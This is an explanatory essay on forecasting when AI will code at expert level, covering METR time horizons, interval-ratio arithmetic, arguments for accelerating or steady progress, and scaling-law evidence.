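# Forecasting AI's progress from novice to expert coding by the time between milestones

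## How coding ability is measured and how intervals become a forecast

Since 2019, AI systems built on large language models have gone from filling in a missing word of code to finishing software tasks that take a professional days. To estimate when they will program as well as human experts, a forecaster can choose a series of milestones, each a stated level of coding performance, and record when an AI system first reached each one. The calendar time between one milestone and the next is called a milestone interval. If the intervals follow a pattern, the forecaster extends it to the milestones not yet reached.

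Some forecasters expect the remaining intervals between milestones to shrink, some expect them to stay about the same length, and others think the last ones will be the longest. Part of this disagreement comes from measurement, because the length of an interval depends on the scale used and where the milestones are placed on it.

### Three ladders

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. In coding, the rule is usually a program that runs the submitted code and checks what it does. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used example, takes its tasks from large open-source projects such as matplotlib and django. It includes only tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check.

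The simplest way to set milestones on a benchmark is by error rate, the share of tasks that a system fails. Milestones might be error rates of 50%, 25%, 10% and 5%. Every system faces the same tasks, so the dates are easy to compare, but the milestones cover a narrow range of ability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, point out that designers often select tasks because current models fail them, and that models then approach the top score on new benchmarks increasingly quickly. Their data also show how narrow a range one set of tasks can cover. On very short tasks, OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 succeeded 40% of the time, while 2024 models hardly ever failed. On a set of longer tasks that does separate the later models, GPT-3 scored zero.

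Programming contests provide another scale for measuring coding ability. Contestants solve problems under a time limit, and each gets a rating based on how their results compare with those of the others. An AI system that enters on the same terms also gets a rating, so milestones can be defined as human positions, such as the median contestant or the top 1%. This scale compares AI systems directly with people, but only with those who enter contests.

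The time horizon measures an AI's ability by how long tasks take skilled humans. It is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the AI will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. It is useful for forecasting because it puts models of very different ability on the same scale. GPT-2 has a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, has one of about 110 minutes. Each doubling of the horizon can serve as a milestone.

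### How METR calculates a time horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks. In the shortest, a person takes a few seconds to pick out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data between two formats, which requires inferring the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. In one of the longest, an engineer spends eight hours rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster.

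These lengths come mostly from timing skilled people. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, 2,529 hours in all, and set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary mean. For 21 tasks without usable timings, researchers estimated the length. Each AI attempted each task about eight times, and every run counted as a success or a failure.

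The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to each AI's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each AI. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the predicted success rate is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Under this formula, the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the error rate) fall linearly with the logarithm of task length.

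The same curve yields a horizon for any other success rate. METR's research note on modelling assumptions (2026) gives the horizon at success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), which at 80% is h(1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is five, β is about 0.86, and a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of a little over 3 hours. It would succeed on roughly 65% of 8-hour tasks and 36% of 32-hour tasks. Extrapolating the curve would give a 99% horizon below five minutes, but METR does not report horizons at that level, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few broken ones could substantially change the result. A milestone therefore needs a success rate as well as a task length. The choice of success rate changes the forecast date considerably but has so far made little difference to the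 pace, since the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate in the 2025 data.

A 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works. On tasks it completes, the AI is usually several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across 2-hour tasks, not the chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task's length also has to come from a single connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

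The human timings are the weakest part of the procedure, especially for long tasks. When METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of them had lengths of eight hours or more, but only 5 of those lengths came from timing people. The original suite also had few mid-length tasks. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) counted just 14 between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 sat. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in human times included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. This would be expected if most of the error multiplies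 all horizons by a similar factor, which shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. Errors in the human timings are therefore a bigger problem for determining which milestone a given system has reached than for measuring the intervals between milestones.

### What "novice" and "expert" refer to

On a scale based on error rates, "novice" and "expert" have no meaning until people have attempted the same tasks as the AI. Experts do not score 100%; METR's contractors succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks. On a scale based on contest results, a novice might be a first-time entrant or someone who has never written a program, and an expert might be anyone from a strong amateur to the world champion. The median contestant has usually had a fair amount of practice, so a forecast that starts there omits the progress from beginner to that level.

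The time-horizon scale does not include novices. It measures tasks by how long they take skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average and mostly come from leading universities, so even a one-minute horizon refers to a skilled person's minute. "From novice to expert" therefore has to be defined as a pair of task lengths. One hour is a defensible lower end, since Kwa and colleagues judge that the shortest tasks that could stand alone as economically relevant projects take about that long. For an upper end they use a working month of 167 hours, partly because new employees begin to justify their pay at around that point.

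Even after settling the task lengths, the forecaster has to specify whose working time they measure. METR's contractors start each task unfamiliar with the software, while its maintainers already know it. On four issues from METR's own code where both groups were timed, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. At those ratios, a horizon of 16 contractor-hours would correspond to roughly one to three maintainer-hours, and a target stated in maintainer time would be two to four doublings further away than the same number of hours in contractor time. Four small fixes are thin evidence for jobs that last months, and the gap may well narrow on longer jobs because a contractor would have time to learn the code.

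"Expert level" could also be defined as the point at which an AI matches the people who took the test. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to their own contractors and got a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours, which o3 had already passed in April 2025. They consider this figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early. The online analysis *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had roughly caught up with METR's contractors. But if better-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, it estimates that the model matched them only on tasks of up to 35.9 minutes.

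The expert milestone can lie in the past or years ahead, depending on how "expert" is defined. A forecaster who defines the novice and expert milestones after looking at the dates can, without being dishonest, end up with the pair that shows the pattern they favour. Forecasters therefore need to define both milestones, the success rate and the kind of human used for comparison before they look at the dates.

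### From intervals to a date

Suppose that the first remaining interval lasts d and that each later interval is r times as long as the one before it. The number r is the interval ratio. Below 1, milestones come faster and faster; above 1, they spread out. The time for n intervals is the sum

T = d + dr + dr² + … + dr^(n−1)

Multiplying both sides by r and subtracting the result from the original cancels everything except the first term and the last, which leaves T(1 − r) = d(1 − r^n). Hence

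T = d(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

and when r = 1, so that all intervals are equal, T = nd.

For example, growth from a 16-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour working year is a factor of 125, or just under seven doublings, since 2^7 is 128. We assume the first doubling takes 131 days, the average that METR measured for models released since 2023. The table gives the days elapsed at each step for three values of r.

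| Horizon reached | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 131 | 131 | 131 |
| 64 hours | 249 | 262 | 275 |
| 128 hours | 355 | 393 | 434 |
| 256 hours | 451 | 524 | 608 |
| 512 hours | 536 | 655 | 800 |
| 1,024 hours | 614 | 786 | 1,011 |
| 2,048 hours | 683 | 917 | 1,243 |

The seven doublings take about 1.9 years at r = 0.9, 2.5 years at r = 1 and 3.4 years at r = 1.1. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts. They start from the task length above which METR called measurements on its earlier suite unreliable, and the best systems have since passed that length. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week. Starting at 40 hours would leave between five and six doublings.

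The three columns differ little at first. After two doublings, about eight or nine months in, the fastest path is only 26 days ahead of the slowest, but after seven the gap is 560 days. Small differences in r that are hard to detect in the early record therefore strongly affect the later dates. When r is below 1, the shrinking intervals add up to a finite total of d/(1 − r), or 1,310 days in the example. Taken literally, this means the horizon becomes infinite on that day. That result is not necessarily absurd, since Kwa and colleagues note that an AI able to do every task human experts can do, whatever its length, would have an infinite time horizon by definition. But it depends on r staying the same at every step, and nothing in the formula justifies that assumption.

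An error in the starting horizon changes the forecast much less than an error in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues show this with OpenAI's o1, using a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. Reaching a 167-hour horizon would then take eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, it would take one more doubling, or 0.6 years longer. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would take 4.8 years longer.

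### What it takes to estimate the interval ratio

Two dated milestones give only one interval, which is not enough to estimate r. A third gives a second interval, and the ratio of the two is a single estimate of r, with no indication of how far off it might be. This estimate is sensitive to errors in the middle date, because that date ends one interval and begins the next, so any error lengthens one and shortens the other. Suppose systems really passed three milestones on days 0, 131 and 262, so that r is 1. Recording the middle date ten days late would give an r of 0.86, and recording it ten days early would give 1.17. In the seven-doublings example, with d still at 131 days, those two values give 1.7 years and 4.2 years.

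Ten days is a small error in this field. Companies release models weeks or months apart, and the first model past a milestone has usually overshot it, so the date depends on release schedules as well as capability. The horizons are uncertain too. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% range from 170 to 729, so the true value could be more than twice the estimate or just over half of it. Errors that all models share largely cancel out of r, but errors that grow with task length do not. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that the people timed on the harder tasks may have been more skilled, which outsiders cannot check without more data from METR.

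More milestones help, and so does fitting a curve through every model instead of using only the first model to reach each milestone. When horizons are plotted on a logarithmic scale, r below 1 appears as an upward bend, but bends are hard to detect. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four differently shaped trends to METR's results and found that they matched equally well. The four included exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

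All the milestones also have to be measured on the same scale. METR's move to the larger suite lowered its estimate for the original GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes. The gap between the two models grew from 4.7 doublings to 5.9, though the time between their releases stayed the same. Anyone who took early milestones from one suite and late ones from the other would find a change of pace that came partly from the change of tasks.

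Using a single suite of tasks does not guarantee equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI systems and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A system whose ability grew at a constant rate would pass through the flat range quickly and then appear to slow down, giving an r above 1 even without any change in the pace of research.

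Nguyen and Fithian's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason in advance why longer tasks should follow the same line. There could be more flat or steep stretches. In the seven-doublings example, six of the seven steps are entirely above that length. METR has begun to extend its measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original.

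## The case that each step will take less time than the last

In March 2025, soon after METR published its first time horizons, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, commented that the trend should be superexponential, with each doubling taking perhaps 10% less calendar time than the one before (an interval ratio of 0.9). He and a colleague, Eli Lifland, roughly estimated that at this pace AI would match professionals on tasks of any length by 2028.

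Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used the same 10% in *Timelines Forecast*, the forecast behind the scenario. Lifland gave the accelerating case a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton considers it unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. These figures are only partly comparable, because Hilton's concerns a curve fitted to past results, while the case for acceleration rests mostly on arguments about horizons that nobody has measured yet.

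The idea of intervals that shrink by a constant factor goes back at least to 1985, when the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a version that Ord (2026) describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In this scenario, computers are doubling in speed every two years when AI systems take over the research that speeds them up. Each doubling makes those systems work twice as fast, so the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the whole infinite series ends after four years. Solomonoff's milestones were doublings of computer speed rather than cuts in the error rate of code, but the reasoning has the same form, with an interval ratio of 0.5.

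For coding, three arguments point to a ratio below 1, and each could hold without the others.

### An AI that can do tasks of any length

Kwa and colleagues noted that an AI that can do everything human experts can do has an infinite time horizon. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so if such an AI is ever built, the horizon must have grown faster than any exponential before then. Kokotajlo gave the example of an AI that reliably does tasks that take professionals ten years. It would be strange if this AI needed four more doublings, and perhaps another two years of development, before it could do tasks that take them 160 years.

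The argument depends on measuring tasks by how long they take people. Lifland, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), contrasts this with measuring intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps in a task. An infinite score on the intrinsic scale seems impossible, because some tasks will always have too many steps for a given system. An infinite score on the human scale only requires the AI to match people. In chess, for example, the thinking time a grandmaster would need to beat the best program would have risen for years and then become infinite once programs were unbeatable, without a matching jump in how well they played.

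Even a system much better than people might fail at tasks of some lengths through bad luck. To examine this, Lifland imagines human coders who work 100 times faster than normal. Such a coder could make 100 attempts at a task in the time a normal coder needs for one. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, at least one will succeed 87% of the time, provided the coder can recognise a success. Lifland concludes that an AI far better than people would probably, but not certainly, have an infinite horizon.

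*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* objects that the argument "somewhat begs the question". If AI that surpasses people at everything requires superexponential growth, that could equally be a reason to doubt that the current trend leads to such AI. That AI could also have a horizon of thousands or millions of years rather than an infinite one. A forecaster who already expected steady growth to produce expert coders by a certain date has no reason to bring that date forward, because the argument only adds another milestone well beyond expert coding.

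The human scale also becomes unreliable for very long tasks. METR bases a task's length on the times of people who succeeded at it, but most people never succeed at the hardest tasks. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after about seven years of work, but that does not mean another mathematician could do so in seven years. An AI that succeeded at half of the tasks that took successful people ten years might already surpass the best experts, and steady growth could reach that horizon because it is finite.

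### Skills that carry over to longer tasks

Doubling the horizon may also require fewer new skills when the tasks are already long. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* compares going from one second to one day with going from one year to 100,000 years. Both are between 16 and 17 doublings, but the group expects the first to require more new skills.

People manage a long project by treating it as a series of smaller ones. Lifland lists the abilities involved: making and revising plans, sensing which directions are promising, breaking a task into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. A programmer uses these abilities on each part of a project and on the whole, so an improvement in any of them helps with tasks of many lengths. Very short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, and knowing one programming library helps little with another.

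Kokotajlo's comment assumes that AI lacks a finite number of human skills, that each skill becomes necessary at some task length, and that AI acquires them at a constant rate. The time between milestones then depends on how many more skills each one requires. In an invented example, AI needs 20 more skills to go from one-hour to ten-hour tasks, 10 more to reach 100-hour tasks, and 5 more to reach 1,000-hour tasks. At one new skill a month, the three steps take 20, 10 and 5 months.

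The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. An AI could keep getting slightly better at planning for years, without a sudden jump in ability. Long tasks are also harder to learn from. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that developers can have a model practise predicting the next word billions of times, but cannot give it that much practice at founding companies.

The evidence that skills carry over comes mainly from people. Employers use week-long trials to fill jobs that last for years, because people who do well in the trial tend to do well in the job. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* points out that AIs can already pass many such trials but can do far fewer of the jobs. One possible reason is that people keep learning as they work on a long project, while a model might have to be retrained to learn as much.

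METR's tasks also look more like work trials than ordinary work. Even if progressing to longer stretches of a real project gets easier once an AI can handle a week, its horizon measured on METR's tasks may be several months by then. According to the same essay, acceleration is still plausible, particularly inside AI companies, where few projects seem to last much longer than a year.

### AI that speeds up AI research

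Even if each doubling requires as much improvement as the last, intervals can shrink if AI that codes better helps to build its successors faster. Kwa and colleagues thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, roughly where the best models are now. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, evidence that AIs are useful for this research at a lower level of ability than expected is also a reason to expect faster progress.

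Faster coding speeds up research, but by a smaller factor. If writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it three times as fast, the researcher's output rises by only 36%. Researchers spend much of their remaining time waiting for experiments, and part of AI progress comes from buying more computers rather than from research.

Six estimates that Lifland collected put the overall speed-up from early-2025 AI at about 9%. Lifland's median guess was that AI research would go 8.5 times as fast once AI could do all the coding of a leading company's best engineer. In the corrected version of the forecasting model, the speed-up halfway to that point is only 1.87 times, so most of the gain comes late. The measured trend already includes the help researchers get from AI, so only further help would shorten the intervals.

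Diminishing returns work against this feedback, because researchers tend to find the easier improvements first. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, asked which would be stronger once AI did all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. They compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed for a given result fell to one-eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, in which case the feedback would outweigh diminishing returns and progress would keep accelerating. Training runs that take months and a shortage of computers for experiments would slow this down, though they think developers could plausibly work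 around both.

Their comparison translates into an interval ratio. Let ρ be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/ρ) times as much research as the one before. But it also lets the same computers do twice as much research per day, so

r = 2^(1/ρ) / 2

This assumes that AI does all the research and that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. If ρ is 1, the two forces cancel and r is 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates ρ at 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The central estimate gives an r of 0.96, and the range for r runs from 0.66, which means rapid acceleration, to 2.3, which means each interval is more than twice as long as the last. These intervals are between doublings of software efficiency, which may not happen at the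 same rate as doublings of the time horizon.

Tadepalli's own model allows for humans still doing some of the research. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, because the tasks left to humans would otherwise limit progress. It also has to get more done per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do, because the same computers are spread over more tasks as its range grows. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations.

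The model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the range of tasks is growing, and that growth is probably fast enough to support a self-sustaining acceleration. Efficiency was the weaker of the two factors in 80% of simulations, so coding horizons could keep rising quickly without starting such an acceleration. The 49% estimate also leaves out possible shortages of computing power for experiments and training, which would make acceleration less likely.

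### Infinitely many doublings in 1,310 days

If each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before (r = 0.9) and the first takes 131 days, infinitely many doublings finish in 1,310 days. Ten doublings at a steady 131 days each would take the same time and would raise a 16-hour horizon to about eight working years.

The accelerating path looks ordinary at first, and the first six or seven doublings take half of the 1,310 days. The horizon passes 1,000 working years with about 220 days left and reaches 10,000 about nine weeks later. By the start of the final day, it has doubled 68 times. Between then and the start of the final second, it doubles another 108 times, which multiplies it by more than 10^32.

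Critics consider this absurd because a company could not add much computing power or data in nine weeks, and could not even train a new model in the final day. They ask what would make the AI so much better.

Defenders reply that the horizon is only a measure, and that an infinite horizon means the AI can do tasks of any length. An AI with a 1,000-year horizon is compared with a person who has 1,000 years to work, and the AI gets time in proportion, so it does not have to do all that work in an afternoon.

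A measure can become infinite even when a system improves at a steady rate. Suppose a system fails 16% of its tasks and this error rate falls by one percentage point a month. The rate halves to 8% after eight months, to 4% after another four and to 2% after another two, and it reaches zero after sixteen months in total. By then it has halved infinitely many times, and the average number of tasks between failures has become infinite. Ord gives a similar example and calls such a case a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of scale.

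This reply weakens the case in another way, because if the infinity comes only from the scale, an enormous horizon is no reason to expect enormously fast research. As Ord notes, the horizon measures how long a task an AI can handle, not how fast it works, and an AI with an infinite METR horizon could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. The nine-week jump from 1,000 to 10,000 years also remains unexplained unless the longer tasks require almost no additional skill, so the reply works only if the argument about skills is right.

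Another odd feature of the formula for the total time, d/(1 − r), is that it does not contain the starting horizon. An AI that started at 16 seconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that started at 16 hours. Lifland answers that the doubling time should depend on the AI's current ability. A 16-second AI would be at an earlier, slower point on the same curve, where a doubling takes about 455 days rather than 131. If a forecaster lowers the estimate of today's horizon but keeps the measured doubling time, the whole curve has to shift later.

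### Acceleration that never becomes infinite

Doubling times can keep shrinking forever without the horizon becoming infinite on any date. Suppose the first doubling takes 131 days, the second takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on. Each interval is shorter than the last, but the ratio of each interval to the one before rises towards 1, and the total time has no upper limit. After 1,310 days, the horizon would have doubled more than 12,000 times but would still be finite.

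Ord calls growth "singular" if it becomes infinite at a finite date, and treats it as a special case of superexponential growth. The two are easy to confuse because many economic models set the rate of progress equal to a power of the current level of technology. In those models, any growth faster than exponential is also singular. Tadepalli's model is one of these, so its conditions for lasting acceleration are also its conditions for singular growth. Other equations allow superexponential growth that stays finite at every date.

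Whether a feedback loop could make the horizon infinite by some date depends on the generation time, which is how long one AI system takes to produce an improved successor. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, and successive models multiply the horizon by 2, 4 and 16. These are one, two and four doublings, so the average doubling time falls from four months to two and then to one. If the pattern continued, doubling times would approach zero. But the horizon would stay finite on every date, because only three generations fit into a year and each adds a finite amount.

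Ord proves that such a loop can produce singular growth only if the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains together exceed every limit. Ord doubts that generation times can shrink that fast. AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but a better training run takes months and new chip-making equipment can take decades. Growth is more likely to accelerate for a period, settle into a faster but steady exponential, and eventually level off.

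A lower limit on doubling times would make little difference to a forecast of expert coding. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a 30-day limit would not apply until the fifteenth. The seven doublings from 16 hours to a working year would take 683 days with or without the limit.

### When acceleration starts and how strong it is

If an infinite horizon is possible, r must fall below 1 at some point. That argument is equally compatible with each doubling taking 1%, 10% or 20% less time than the last. The table again starts from a 16-hour horizon and a first doubling that takes 131 days.

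| Interval ratio r | Days to a working-year horizon | Days to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 518 | 655 |
| 0.9 | 683 | 1,310 |
| 0.95 | 790 | 2,620 |
| 0.99 | 890 | 13,100 |
| 1 | 917 | never |

If each doubling takes 99% as long as the one before (r = 0.99), the horizon becomes infinite after 36 years, as it must for the argument to hold, but it reaches a working year only 27 days earlier than it would at a steady pace. Acceleration could also start too late to affect that date. If the first seven doublings took 131 days each and only later ones were shorter, the horizon would reach a working year on day 917, the same day as without acceleration.

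Lifland accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until just before the horizon becomes infinite, but thinks the acceleration will more likely show earlier. From personal experience of coding, Lifland guesses that the acceleration becomes substantial for tasks that take weeks to months, where planning and correcting errors start to matter most, but does not regard this guess as strong evidence. Part of the path from 16 hours to a working year lies in that range, so if the guess is right, acceleration would affect forecasts of expert coding.

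The 10% in Kokotajlo's comment refers to calendar time, while Lifland's more recent central estimate of 8% refers to effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software running on it. Each doubling of the horizon would need 8% less growth in effective compute than the last, counted in factors of ten. If the rate of that growth also fell by 8% from one doubling to the next, because computers became too expensive to keep adding at the same rate, each doubling would take the same amount of calendar time.

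## The case that each step will take about as long as the last

If error rates fall as a power law in compute and compute grows exponentially, every halving of the error rate takes the same calendar time, so the interval ratio is 1. Equal doubling times therefore don't require acceleration and rising costs to cancel out by chance.

Transistor prices followed a similar pattern, halving every year or two, which is one version of Moore's law. Under Wright's law, each doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the cost of a unit by about the same percentage, so exponential growth in chip production made prices fall at a steady rate. Sourbut's (2026) best guess, in *a slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing*, is that AI improves in the same way, with training data in place of production. In this account, a coding task is a string of subtasks, and an AI fails when it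 reaches one it has not learned to do. The share of subtasks it has not learned shrinks as it trains on more relevant examples, and developers have increased the supply of examples roughly exponentially.

### Why each halving takes the same time

Suppose the error rate e depends on C, the computing power that goes into training:

e = aC^(−α)

Here a and α are constants. Halving the error rate e takes 2^(1/α) times as much computing power, whatever the starting point. If computing power grows by a factor of g each year, each halving takes ln 2/(α ln g) years. With α at 0.5 and g at 4, for example, the error rate halves every year, from 8% to 4%, 2% and then 1%. Milestones set at each halving are therefore a year apart, even though the yearly gain in accuracy shrinks from four percentage points to one.

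Some measurements fit a power law closely. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) tested models that reason by generating a series of images. The median error per step fell from 17.4% for a model with 7.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to 6.4% for one with 130 million. A power law fitted to the smaller models predicted the error of a model with 458 million parameters to within 2% on one set of tasks and 8% on another. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy also rises predictably with training compute.

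Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found less consistent results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, which reviewed existing data on whether a model's errors in predicting text can forecast its performance on tasks. The results closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

Some errors may also remain no matter how much computing power is added. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) includes a constant term for these errors in its power law. The term shrinks as models get more attempts at each problem, and is close to zero at about 100 attempts. With a single attempt, these errors would make the later intervals longer. Suppose a model always fails 2% of tasks and the rest of its error rate halves every year. Its total error rate would take 1.4 years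 to fall from 10% to 5% and 2.6 years to fall from 5% to 2.5%, and would never reach 1.25%.

### From step errors to task length

The same argument extends to time horizons if a long task is a series of steps. Suppose a task has n steps, each step fails with probability e regardless of the others, and any failure ruins the task. The chance of success is then (1 − e)^n. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the 50% horizon, measured in steps:

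n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69/e

The approximation works because ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small. At a step error of 1% the horizon is 69 steps, at 0.5% it is 139 and at 0.25% it is 277. Halving the step error doubles the horizon, so if the error halves at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at the same intervals. This would produce a steady exponential like the one METR first fitted to its data.

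*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to argue that scores on short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising step accuracy from 99.5% to 99.75% barely changes the score on a benchmark of single questions, but it doubles the length of task a model can finish.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a similar conclusion from historical trends rather than individual steps. Time horizons and the computing power that companies spend on research and training both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If compute is also the limit on discovering better algorithms, the horizon must grow as a power of compute. To check this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. On logarithmic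 scales, the horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. It levelled off slightly at the top, but less after they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute. They estimated most of these horizons from other benchmarks, and do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

The power law explains why the intervals are equal better than it explains how long they are. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) treat each word fragment a model writes as a step. Using the exponent from the 2022 Chinchilla study of language-model training, they calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms make it another 3.5 times as effective, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, effective compute grows 14-fold a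 year and a 90-fold increase takes 1.7 years. METR's original doubling time was seven months, about a third of that.

Better prediction of text therefore cannot explain the whole trend. Some of the rest may come from training models directly on coding tasks and letting them reason for longer before they answer. The horizon could still double at regular intervals, but only if these other improvements also continue at a steady rate.

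### Testing models on long, simple tasks

The formula for the horizon assumes that a model is as accurate on the hundredth step as on the first. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

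In the main experiment, the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would need to be about 4.5% per step to produce this, far above the rate on the first step. Larger models lasted more turns, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

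To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of mistakes. When the history was entirely correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Models, including the larger ones, made more new mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models learn to continue a text in the way it has begun. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

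Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. Without it, even very large models could not add up more than six numbers in one turn with 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 when it used reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these results would imply an error rate per step of about 0.01% for GPT-5 and 0.05% for Claude 4 Sonnet. A difference of 0.04 percentage points would then make GPT-5's horizon five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet's.

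Adding numbers is much simpler than programming, where the number and difficulty of the steps depend on the plan. Correcting a mistake also doesn't count in the measure, while a programmer who sees a test fail can fix the code. An AI that repairs some of its errors can have a longer horizon than its step error implies. Its horizon can grow as it gets better at repairing errors, even if it makes just as many.

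### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same idea to METR's results, using minutes of human working time in place of steps. In Ord's model, an AI has the same chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a person, so its 50% horizon is like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An AI with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

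Ord judged that the model matched the data about as well as METR's curve, even though the model has only one number to fit for each AI and the curve has two. The model also explains why 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at the same rate, because halving the chance of failure per minute doubles the horizon at every success rate.

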